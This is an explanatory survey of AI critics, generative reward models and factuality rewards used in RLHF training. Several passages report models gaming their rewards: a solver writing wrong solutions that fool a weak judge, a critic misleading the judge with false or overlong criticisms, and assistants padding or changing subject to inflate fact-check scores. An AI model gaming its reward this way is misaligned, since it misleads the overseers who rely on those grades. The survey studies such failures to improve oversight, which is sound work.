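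In another test, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a grader had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

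The difference is large but has more than one possible cause. The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse than average. Reading a critique may also make a contractor stricter, or persuade them to accept a false alarm. A fairer comparison would have had other contractors re-rate the flagged answers without seeing the critiques. The test shows that a critic can direct graders to answers that are worth rechecking, although about three-quarters of its reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

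### Thoroughness and false alarms

The more problems a critique lists, the more likely it is to include a real one, but also the more likely it is to include a false alarm. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off in the search step by choosing the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of passages commented on

where λ sets how much the search favours longer critiques. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.5 and one with four comments scores 1.1. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 1.7 and 1.5, and the search picks the shorter critique. If λ is 0.3, the totals are 2.1 and 2.3, and it picks the longer one. Developers can therefore change how thorough the critic is without retraining it.

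CriticGPT produced fewer false alarms and nitpicks than ChatGPT, but many more than human reviewers. When contractors worked with CriticGPT, they started with its comments already filled in. They often deleted some but less often added their own, so their main contribution was to filter out bad comments. These teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer false alarms, though still more than critiques by people working alone.

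This filtering is the main safeguard when a critic assists people, but it is imperfect. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2024 post that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing false alarms. These mistakes affect the reward model in the same way as missed errors. If a critic cuts the share of graders who overlook a bug from six in ten to four in ten, the reward model learns to prefer the correct answer instead of the faulty one. But if a false alarm persuades six in ten graders to reject a correct answer, the model learns to prefer the faulty one.

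Nobody knows which balance produces the best assistant. McAleese and colleagues wrote that the ideal experiment would collect separate RLHF data for each setting, but that this was too expensive.

### Whether help leads to better grades

Finding more bugs is useful for RLHF only if it helps graders choose the better answer. McAleese and colleagues tested this on competition programming problems. They showed contractors two solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and gave them 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Giving the contractors critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices.

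The researchers suspected that the critic had too little computing power. They had to generate many solutions to each problem to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, but they generated only one critique per solution. The critics could not spot the resulting bugs. The experiment also used an early critic without the search step, so a stronger one might do better. Still, the critic did not help in the study's closest test of RLHF grading with a known right answer.

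How a model presents its findings also matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, Google's assistant. An AI fact-checker with access to a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for an average human rating. But people did better than the AI on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where it was least confident. The researchers therefore focused on those sentences and tested several ways of helping people check them.

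Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people when the verdict was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so there was no significant gain overall. Showing only search results and quoted evidence worked better, raising accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right and doing no measurable harm when it was wrong. A critique like CriticGPT's is closer to showing the reasoning and verdict, since it gives the grader a conclusion.

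Jain and colleagues got their best results by using the AI's rating when the AI was confident and a majority vote of people who were shown evidence when it was not. This combination was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the group with evidence worked later and could include people from earlier rounds. By a further round, raters had become much more accurate on their own. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A critic that helps new graders may therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

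### What OpenAI did with critics afterwards

In June 2024 OpenAI announced that it was starting to integrate models like CriticGPT into its RLHF labelling, but it has published no results showing how this affected the labels or ChatGPT. In December 2025 Trębacz, who had also worked on CriticGPT, Arnesen and colleagues wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Their remark was about code review for software engineers, and they did not report whether RLHF graders had used such critics.

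The new reviewer is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding system. It can read a project's whole codebase and run code, whereas CriticGPT saw only a question and a short answer. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Within the company, it reviewed every proposed change, and engineers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This suggests that the comments were worth reading, but it does not measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

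Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted more missed errors in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. They described the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take 30 minutes to fix later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with an 80% chance of being correct saves an average of 24 − 5 − 2 = 17 minutes. One with a 20% chance loses an average of 7 minutes (6 − 5 − 8 = −7), so the reviewer should leave it out. Under these assumptions, a comment breaks even when it has a 37.5% chance of being correct.

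For automated checks used in training, they made the opposite choice and prioritized catching as many errors as possible. They also warned that training an assistant too hard against such checks might make it overly cautious. A critic that helps graders falls between the two cases, because its comments take up people's time, as in code review, but the resulting labels also affect every answer the assistant later writes.

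Checking a critique can be harder than it seems. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers struggled to judge whether comments on other people's code were correct. Trębacz had dismissed comments on code from past projects, then found after an hour of investigation that the reviewer was right. Leike and colleagues had argued that checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one. That may still be true, but an RLHF grader with many answers to compare cannot spend an hour on each comment.

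### The missing experiment

Neither OpenAI study trained an assistant on grades made with a critic's help. The obvious experiment would have two groups of graders compare the same answers, one with a critic and one without. Researchers would then train a reward model and an assistant on each set of grades and count each assistant's errors. McAleese and colleagues called this the ideal evaluation but considered it too expensive. They assumed instead that catching more bugs would lead to a better assistant.

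They also said this might not happen, because critics can introduce biases of their own. When graders work alone, some of their mistakes are independent and partly cancel out over many comparisons. A critic can give every grader the same bad advice. If it regularly flags a harmless programming style as a problem, for example, the reward model may learn to penalise that style, and the assistant may learn to avoid it.

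No published study appears to have repeated this experiment with human graders since. The closest work, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), replaces the graders with an AI judge that is weaker than the model it evaluates. It tests whether a critic helps the judge label answers to programming and logic problems as correct or incorrect, compared with a setup in which the model that wrote the answer argues for it unopposed.

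The critic improved the labels in three of five model pairings, where the judge accepted wrong answers less often by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the work much less once it had a critique to read. Human graders may have the same problem if they treat a critique as a substitute for checking the answer themselves. Most of the benefit came from the first critique, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

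Elasky and colleagues tested only the labels. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model with and without a critic. The model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker judge, which did not change during training, decided whether each solution was correct. In one version the judge saw only the solution. In the other it also saw a critique written by the same model acting as a critic. The model earned a higher reward as a solver when the judge accepted the solution, and as a critic when the judge rejected it.

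| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the known answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and a reward based on known answers. The larger benefit came later in training, when the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and accuracy held steady. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that convinced the judge, and its accuracy fell from its peak while its reward kept rising. Steady accuracy is valuable for tasks without known answers, because developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

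Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50 to 150 words because the judge favoured longer arguments. In early tests without a limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length. They also mention a similar experiment by another group, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false criticisms. Both critics earned rewards by influencing the judge. CriticGPT's training was safer in this respect, because the contractors who ranked its critiques knew about at least one real bug.

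Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic using the correct answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspected that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from, or that it changed its verdict too rarely. Saunders and colleagues had found that models could detect some flaws without explaining them. In this test, even a critic that could recognise an error had trouble getting the judge to act on it.

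The experiment is good evidence that a critic can improve the assistant as well as the labels, at least in mathematics with an AI judge. It is weaker evidence for OpenAI's proposal, in which developers train the critic beforehand and people do the grading. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a ready-made critic that did not keep learning alongside the solver gave no improvement over the judge alone.

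## Reward models that write a critique before they score

In the experiments on assisted grading, the critic gave advice and a person or an AI judge made the decision. Developers can also build the critic into the reward model. A generative reward model writes an assessment, much as CriticGPT does, before it scores the answer or picks the better of two. Nobody has to read the assessment before the score reaches the assistant, so developers can use the model on every answer during reinforcement learning.

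Writing a critique first lets a reward model work through an answer before scoring it. Suppose a program crashes on an empty file. The model can trace what the code does with an empty file and base its score on the result, whereas a model that outputs only a number has to detect the problem while reading. Developers can also read the critique to see why an answer scored badly. The disadvantage is that generating text for every answer takes more compute.

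Researchers evaluate reward models in two ways. One is to measure how often the model prefers the better answer on a benchmark of answer pairs. The other, which needs more compute, is to train an assistant with the reward model and test the assistant. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) cites evidence that benchmark accuracy poorly predicts how well the resulting assistant performs. A better benchmark score is therefore only weak evidence that an assistant trained with the reward model will make fewer errors.

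### Critic-RM

An early version of this idea came from Meta. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, wanted a reward model that could write critiques without human examples or a stronger model to imitate. Their method, Critic-RM, had four steps:

1. Llama-3.1-70B wrote ten critiques of each answer in a set of human-labelled pairs, and gave the answer a score from 1 to 10 with each critique.
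2. The researchers kept a pair only if the answer people preferred had the higher average score.
3. The same model either summarised the critiques of each answer or rated them so that the researchers could keep the best two.
4. The researchers trained the model both to write these critiques and to score an answer after reading its critique.

The last step combined two losses:

loss = λ × critique loss + (1 − λ) × reward loss

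The reward loss is the usual one for pairs of answers, except that the model's input includes the critique as well as the answer. Yu and colleagues kept λ at 1 for the first pass through the data, so the model learned only to write critiques. They then lowered it gradually to 0.1 during the second pass. They chose this order because reward models tend to overfit when trained on the same comparisons more than once, while critique-writing benefits from more training. Reversing the order made the reward model less accurate.

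On RewardBench, a test covering chat, reasoning and safety, the two versions of Critic-RM scored 89.6% and 90.5%, while a standard reward model trained on the same data scored 86.4%. This is a gain of 3 to 4 percentage points. Yu and colleagues report an overall improvement of 3.7–7.3%, but these are relative gains from two different comparisons. The 7.3% figure comes from comparing Critic-RM with Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model that they prompted to act as a judge.

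Filtering the critiques seems to have mattered more than writing them. Another method, which learns to write critiques but does not filter them, reached only 87.6% on the same data. Critic-RM also needed fewer labels. Trained on a tenth of the data, it scored about 87.6%, higher than the standard reward model trained on all of it.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the critiques helped a small model correct faulty reasoning. With critiques from Critic-RM, 73.9–74.3% of the final answers were correct, compared with 72.0% with critiques from Llama-3.1-405B. Yu and colleagues report this as a 2.5–3.2% gain in reasoning accuracy, which is also a relative figure. The absolute gain is about 2 points. They did not train an assistant with Critic-RM, so its effect on an assistant's errors is unknown.

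### The right choice for the wrong reason

Critic-RM can choose the answer people prefer and still write a critique that contains an error. In one of the study's examples, a user asked for a description of a difficult decision. The standard reward model gave the higher score to an answer about solving a software bug, which was not what the user had asked for. Critic-RM identified the mismatch and chose the other answer, as people had. But it also wrote that the chosen answer contained no inconsistencies, although that answer describes missing a deadline and then finishing on time. The filter in step 2 would not catch this error, because it checks only whether the scores agree with human preferences.

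The same problem affects generative reward models trained by reinforcement learning. In the usual method, the model writes a critique of two answers and picks one, and it earns a reward if its choice matches the human label. Suppose it finds the real difference in 60% of pairs and guesses in the rest. Half of its guesses will be right, so it chooses correctly 80% of the time, and a quarter of those choices are lucky. Training rewards the critiques behind the lucky choices as much as it rewards sound critiques.

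Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often models choose the correct response but write a flawed critique. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences in writing, and had a language model compare each generated critique with the human one. Among correct choices, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. In mathematics, the models rarely reached a right answer through invalid reasoning, because a guess among many possible answers is unlikely to be correct.

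In one example, a reward model compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It wrote that both were factually correct and chose the first for its structure. The human grader also chose the first, but because the second contained historical errors. An assistant trained on such judgments could learn to organise its answers well without learning to get the facts right.

These percentages may be somewhat too high. A critique counts as flawed if it does not match the human's main points, so a valid criticism that the human overlooked can count against the model.

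### Comparing critiques with human ones

Wang and colleagues added a bonus for good critiques to the usual reward:

- R = −1 if the output is in the wrong format
- R = 0 if the model chooses the wrong answer
- R = 1 + λ × b if the model chooses the right answer

Here b is 1 if the critique is similar enough to the human one and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bonus. The similarity measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's points that the human also made) with recall (the share of the human's points that the model made):

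F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The critique earns the bonus if its F1 is above 0.5. Suppose the human made two main points. A critique that contains only one of them and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67 and it earns the bonus. If it also contains two points the human did not make, precision falls to 0.33 and F1 falls to 0.4, so it earns no bonus. Recall alone would not penalise the extra points, and Wang and colleagues found that using recall alone tended to encourage models to exploit the reward.

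It is much easier to judge whether a critique is sound when there is a human critique to compare it with. On 49 hand-labelled examples, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 49% when it worked alone and 86% when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique.

But most preference datasets contain no written critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained another model, MetaRM, on the examples that had critiques and used it to predict the bonus for the rest. They had to keep updating MetaRM because a fixed version became less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed during training. Giving the bonus only on examples with human critiques was worse than giving no bonus. DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for mathematical proofs, applies a check related to MetaRM to its verifier.

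On seven benchmarks, the bonus raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reward model from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, which does not match its seven individual scores.) Several ordinary reward models of similar size, which output only a number, did better, with the best scoring 68.7%. But the 32-billion-parameter version reached 73.0%, ahead of a 70-billion-parameter ordinary model at 71.8%. Writing critiques may therefore help mainly in larger models.

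Wang and colleagues also trained two assistants that differed only in whether their reward model had the critique bonus. Four AI judges compared the assistants' answers to difficult user requests. On average, they preferred the assistant whose reward model had the bonus in 52.3% of cases and the other in 39.4%, with the rest tied. The lead was 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as judge but only about 6 with two of the others. This is evidence of a better assistant, though the judges rated overall quality and did not count errors.

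The researchers measured correctness more directly by using the reward models to choose among eight answers from an untrained assistant. The assistant alone solved 77.1% of programming problems. Choosing with the bonus-trained reward model raised this to 86.0%, while the other reward model lowered it to 75.0%. The gain on mathematics was smaller, at 67.6% against 66.0%.

### Checking a critique point by point

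A yes-or-no bonus discards much of what a human critique contains. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained an extra model to list the key points that a good critique of a particular pair of answers should make. A second component labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. With m, u and e as the number of points in each category, the critique's score is

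q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

and a correct choice earns 1 + λq. If a critique matches two of four points and omits the others, q is 4/6, or 0.67. If it gets the other two wrong, q is 4/8, or 0.5, so a false statement costs more than an omission. The formula counts only the listed points, however. A critic that invents an unrelated error loses nothing, whereas the F1 score of Wang and colleagues would penalise it.

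EnGRICH also uses the list of points when every critique the model samples for a pair leads to the wrong choice. In that case, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing, so EnGRICH shows it which points one of its critiques missed or got wrong, without revealing the right choice, and asks for another attempt. If the new attempt is correct, it replaces the old one in training.

Li and colleagues trained reward models on 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in per cent.

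| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Reward for the right choice only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Method of Wang and colleagues | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH improved accuracy by about 3 points over rewarding the choice alone, while Wang and colleagues' method made almost no difference. Their original experiments used different base models and more data, so this result does not rule out the gains they reported, but it suggests that those gains depend on the setting.

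The critiques improved as well. With Gemma3-12B, 17% of EnGRICH's correct choices had unreliable critiques, compared with 26% when Li and colleagues removed the bonus for critique quality but kept the guided second attempts.

They then used the Gemma reward models to train a small assistant, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for 100 steps. IFEval tests whether an answer follows precise instructions. The other two tests measure how often an AI judge prefers the assistant's answers to a reference model's.

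| Reward model used | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Trained on the right choice only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Method of Wang and colleagues | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

Of the three tests, IFEval is the most relevant to errors, because failing to follow an instruction is a definite mistake. Only EnGRICH improved the starting assistant's score on it. The other reward models made the assistant's answers more appealing to the judges but slightly worse at following instructions. None of the tests directly measures invented facts or faulty reasoning.

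### A model that judges its own answers

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a generative judge to train a large commercial model, as described in *Kimi K2* (2025). Where known answers or tests were available, the company used them to determine the reward. For requests such as creative writing and open-ended questions, the model wrote several answers, and a version of the same model acting as critic compared them in pairs and ranked them.

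The critic followed three sets of written criteria, or rubrics:

- Core rubrics for all answers covered clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery.
- Prescriptive rubrics prohibited tricks that could win a higher score, such as opening with praise for the question or explaining why the answer is good.
- Moonshot's staff wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of request.

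A model that grades its own answers might gradually start to score them too highly, or reward answers that only look good. To guard against this, Moonshot kept training the critic as the assistant changed, using the assistant's latest answers to tasks where the critic's judgments could be compared with the truth. Moonshot expected this training to improve the critic's judgments of open-ended answers too.

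That expectation is plausible, but the report does not test it. Kimi K2 did well on open-ended requests, and in July 2025 it ranked fifth on a public leaderboard based on users' votes. But Moonshot did not train a version without the self-critique reward, so nobody can tell how much the reward contributed.

The rubrics are also poorly suited to reducing errors. Moonshot lists factual accuracy as an aim of the method, but none of the core rubrics measures whether an answer is correct. The rules also penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong", which Moonshot acknowledges may favour confident answers and lead the model to overstate its certainty. InstructGPT hedges instead, but neither assistant's tone depends on whether it is likely to be right.

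Self-judging has since spread. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4 serves as its own rubric-guided reward model, while Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes a rubric and then ranks answers in a tournament. They add that neither company has reported whether its judge's scores are calibrated, that is, whether answers given an 80% chance of being correct are correct about 80% of the time.

### Using the judge's confidence

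A judge model that prints a single score doesn't show how uncertain that score is. Suppose it gives a 60% probability to a score of 7 out of 10 for each of two answers, and the remaining 40% to an 8 for the first answer and a 3 for the second. It prints a 7 for both, but the probability-weighted average is 7.4 for the first and 5.4 for the second.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use this average as the score:

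R = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + p_G v_G

where p is the probability that the judge gives to each possible score v. They also average over repeated judgments and over several criteria. On records of AI agents at work, ordinary printed scores produced ties in 27% of comparisons. Increasing the number of possible scores in the average from 1 to 20 raised the share of pairs the judge ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. The benefit to an assistant was smaller. When Kwok and colleagues used the score to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics, the model learned about 1.1 times as efficiently from the same number of samples.

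Agnihotri and Kapoor went further and tested whether a judge's confidence could replace known answers. Their judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter model, writes no critique. It reads a problem and a solution and gives the probability that the final answer is correct. The researchers ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results, because judges tend to favour one position. They then correct the probability p with a formula fitted to 1,024 labelled answers:

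r = σ( a × log( p / (1 − p) ) + b )

Here σ is the same function as in the reward-model loss. The number a scales the judge's confidence, and b shifts it up or down. The reward is r.

The training runs used the same small assistant, Qwen3-1.7B, and the same 5,584 mathematics problems. Only the reward differed. The table shows the assistant's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 other problems.

| Reward | Accuracy |
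|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Same base model as judge, without the special training | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Known answers | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge worked as well as known answers, and the random reward shows that the gain did not come from the training procedure alone. This is the clearest evidence here that a learned judge can reduce an assistant's errors. The evidence that calibration helped is weaker, because the 1.3-point lead over the ordinary judge could be due to chance. The judge was about 15 times larger than the assistant, so it could probably solve many of the problems itself. Agnihotri and Kapoor did not test a judge that writes critiques, so the experiment cannot show whether critiques would have helped.

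The same judge can look for errors inside a solution. Asked which step contains the first mistake, it gives a probability for each step and for there being no mistake. The researchers turn this into a progress score, the expected share of the solution that comes before the first error. If the judge is certain that a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 7, the score is 0.6. The reward for a solution is then

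r + (1 − r) × 0.5 × progress

so if the judge gives that solution a 20% chance of being correct, it earns 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.44. A failed attempt that was nearly right earns more than one that went wrong at the start.

One experiment tested whether the judge was finding real errors. The assistant restarted failed solutions from just before and just after the step the judge had identified. It reached the right answer in 13.3% of restarts from before the step and 6.9% of restarts from after it. There was no such drop with randomly chosen steps.

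This reward was less successful on hard problems. The researchers trained the assistant on 1,758 problems that it usually failed, and its accuracy on MATH500 rose to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training with known answers. The judge had become overconfident, giving these solutions an average 28% chance of being correct when only 17% were. Correct solutions earned an average reward of 0.73 and incorrect ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than between the 1 and 0 that known answers give. Combining known answers with the progress score gave the best accuracy, 75.7%, though the differences between the three accuracies could be due to chance.

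The judge was also overconfident about programming. When it gave a program more than a 90% chance of being correct, the program was correct only 74% of the time, compared with 87% for mathematics. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the judge reading the code without running it, which makes it easy to miss a rare input that causes a failure.

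## Rewarding factual accuracy in open-ended answers

The errors chat users meet most often are false statements in ordinary prose, such as a wrong date in a biography or an invented side effect in medical advice. Such answers can't be tested by running them, as code can, and no answer key lists everything a good biography might contain. Human preferences are a poor substitute for these checks. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models inherit that preference.

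Developers can look up the statements in an answer, or have a checker do so automatically. *EvidenceRL* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which training assistants on preferences derived from FActScore, an automated fact-checking measure, worked better than training them on preferences from human labellers.

### From an answer to a reward

Spiegel, Khurana and two colleagues designed a simple version at a hackathon in September 2023, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published it on its blog. For each question and answer, a search tool retrieves ten related documents from sources such as Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. A language model then judges whether the answer agrees with the documents and gives the whole answer a score between 0 and 1, which serves as the reward. The designers reported no results, but they expected the method to reduce false statements and recommended using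 it alongside an ordinary reward model.

A single judgment of a long answer can easily overlook one false detail. Later methods therefore check each claim separately:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that are each either true or false.
2. A search engine retrieves evidence about each claim.
3. A language model judges whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. A formula turns the verdicts into a reward.

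Suppose an assistant writes that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won Nobel Prizes in physics and literature. This sentence contains four claims, which are her birthplace, her birth year, the physics prize and the literature prize. The evidence supports the first three, but Curie's second prize was in chemistry. The answer's precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supports, is 75%.

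The checker's verdicts depend on what its search finds. If a true claim appears only in an obscure archive, the checker will probably count it as unsupported. Training on this reward therefore discourages some true statements as well as false ones.

### A full training study

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used this procedure to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small assistant from Meta. They first found that reasoning training on mathematics and code does not make a model more factual. On six tests of long answers, evidence supported 44.7% of the claims made by DeepSeek-R1, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without that training.

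The researchers had another model write 7,000 questions that call for factual knowledge. The assistant wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answer to each question that had the highest precision. They used the other 4,000 questions for GRPO, in which the assistant wrote four answers to each question and the checker provided the reward.

Chen and colleagues checked answers with VeriScore, an existing method that searches Google for evidence. The original version took about two minutes per answer, so checking all 16,000 answers one after another would have taken about 22 days. They ran many searches and judged many claims at the same time, which cut the average to less than five seconds per answer.

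The reward for an answer was

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

where T is the number of claims and F is the number that the evidence supports. B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, while λ and μ set the weights of the last two. An answer in the wrong format earned −1.

### Why precision is not enough

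A reward for precision alone, meaning the share of claims that are true, can favour answers that say less. If one answer makes ten claims, nine of them true, and another makes two safe claims, both true, the second scores higher (100% against 90%) even though it contains seven fewer true claims.

In the fine-tuning stage, choosing the most precise answers raised average precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but also reduced the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5.

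The formula counteracts this in two ways. Chen and colleagues added 1 to T to avoid dividing by zero, but this also favours longer answers. The answer with nine true claims out of ten now scores 9/11, or 0.82, while the one with two out of two scores 2/3, or 0.67. The detail term also rewards each supported claim, although each one adds less than the one before.

An assistant can also add true claims to its answer by changing the subject. In an early experiment, the researchers asked who Leon Wildes was. The assistant replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. This answer scored well for both precision and detail, which is why the formula includes a term for relevance.

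The table shows what happened when Chen and colleagues trained the assistant with different combinations of the three terms. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained assistant's answer to the original assistant's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
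| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone made the answers less helpful but did not reduce the number of supported claims here, perhaps because of the added 1. Adding the detail term gave the best precision but the worst win rate as judged by GPT-4o, because the assistant padded its answers with true but less relevant statements.

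For their main model, Chen and colleagues used precision and relevance without the detail term. Unsupported claims fell by half while supported claims rose by 23%, so the assistant did not simply say less. Still, nearly a third of its claims were unsupported. The last row also shows that errors can rise with little change in precision. With λ at 0.1, precision was only about a point lower than the main model's, but there were 17.0 unsupported claims per answer instead of 10.8 because the answers made more claims.

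No one checked these results by hand because human fact-checking costs an estimated $4 per answer. The training checker and the final test used different language models, but both followed the VeriScore method. If VeriScore regularly accepts a certain kind of false claim, the assistant could have learned to make more such claims without lowering its test score.

### Other ways to score the verdicts

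*Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a simpler alternative, a binary reward that depends only on whether the answer contradicts the retrieved documents. This reward is more lenient toward unverifiable claims, because claims that the documents do not mention do not lower it. But it penalizes long answers more. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing the check, an answer with two claims passes about 90% of the time and one with ten claims only about 60% of the time, even though both have the same expected precision.

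*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Baichuan built claim-checking into the training of a medical model. The company found fault with the usual penalty, the number of false claims divided by the total number. If one of an answer's four claims is false, the penalty is 0.25, but the model can cut it to 0.1 by repeating its true claims in other words until the answer has ten claims. Baichuan therefore groups claims with the same meaning and checks one from each group. It also adjusts the penalty according to how well the answer performs the medical task, so that the model doesn't sacrifice medical reasoning for accuracy.

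*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead collects the evidence before training begins, as a list of relevant facts for each question. It adds a score from an ordinary reward model to keep the answers readable, and a penalty for excessive length.

The checking model can also make mistakes. It may accept a fluent answer because it sounds plausible, which *MARCH* (2026) calls "circular confirmation". To prevent this, *MARCH* withholds some information from the checker so that it has to compare the claims with the evidence.

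### Why assistants guess instead of admitting ignorance

A checker's reward also affects what an assistant does when it does not know the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that assistants invent facts because both stages of their training encourage it.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when writing answers is at least about twice its error rate on the simpler task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. This holds if the model's probabilities are well calibrated and wrong answers far outnumber right ones. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

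A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but later training and testing discourage it from doing so. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so an assistant that is 30% sure gains an average of 0.3 points by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing invented facts.

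OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The small model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, which implies that it declined to answer about half. The older model scores slightly better if only correct answers count, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

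Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and scoring it as follows:

- a correct answer earns 1 point
- "I don't know" earns 0
- a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points

With this penalty, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. For 75%, the paper gives 2 points, but the formula gives 3. At the 50% threshold, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

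The proposal is for benchmarks, but the same reasoning applies to a checker's reward. In Chen and colleagues' formula, an answer that makes no claims earns 0 for precision, while one that makes a single true claim earns 0.5. An assistant that knows nothing about the question therefore gains by guessing, unless the relevance term favours an honest refusal. If F of an answer's T claims are supported, another claim raises the expected precision term only if its chance of being supported is greater than F / (T + 1). The reward therefore encourages guessing more when the answer is already less accurate. If nine of ten claims are supported, the next one needs a chance above 82%, but if only two of four are supported, anything above 40% is enough.

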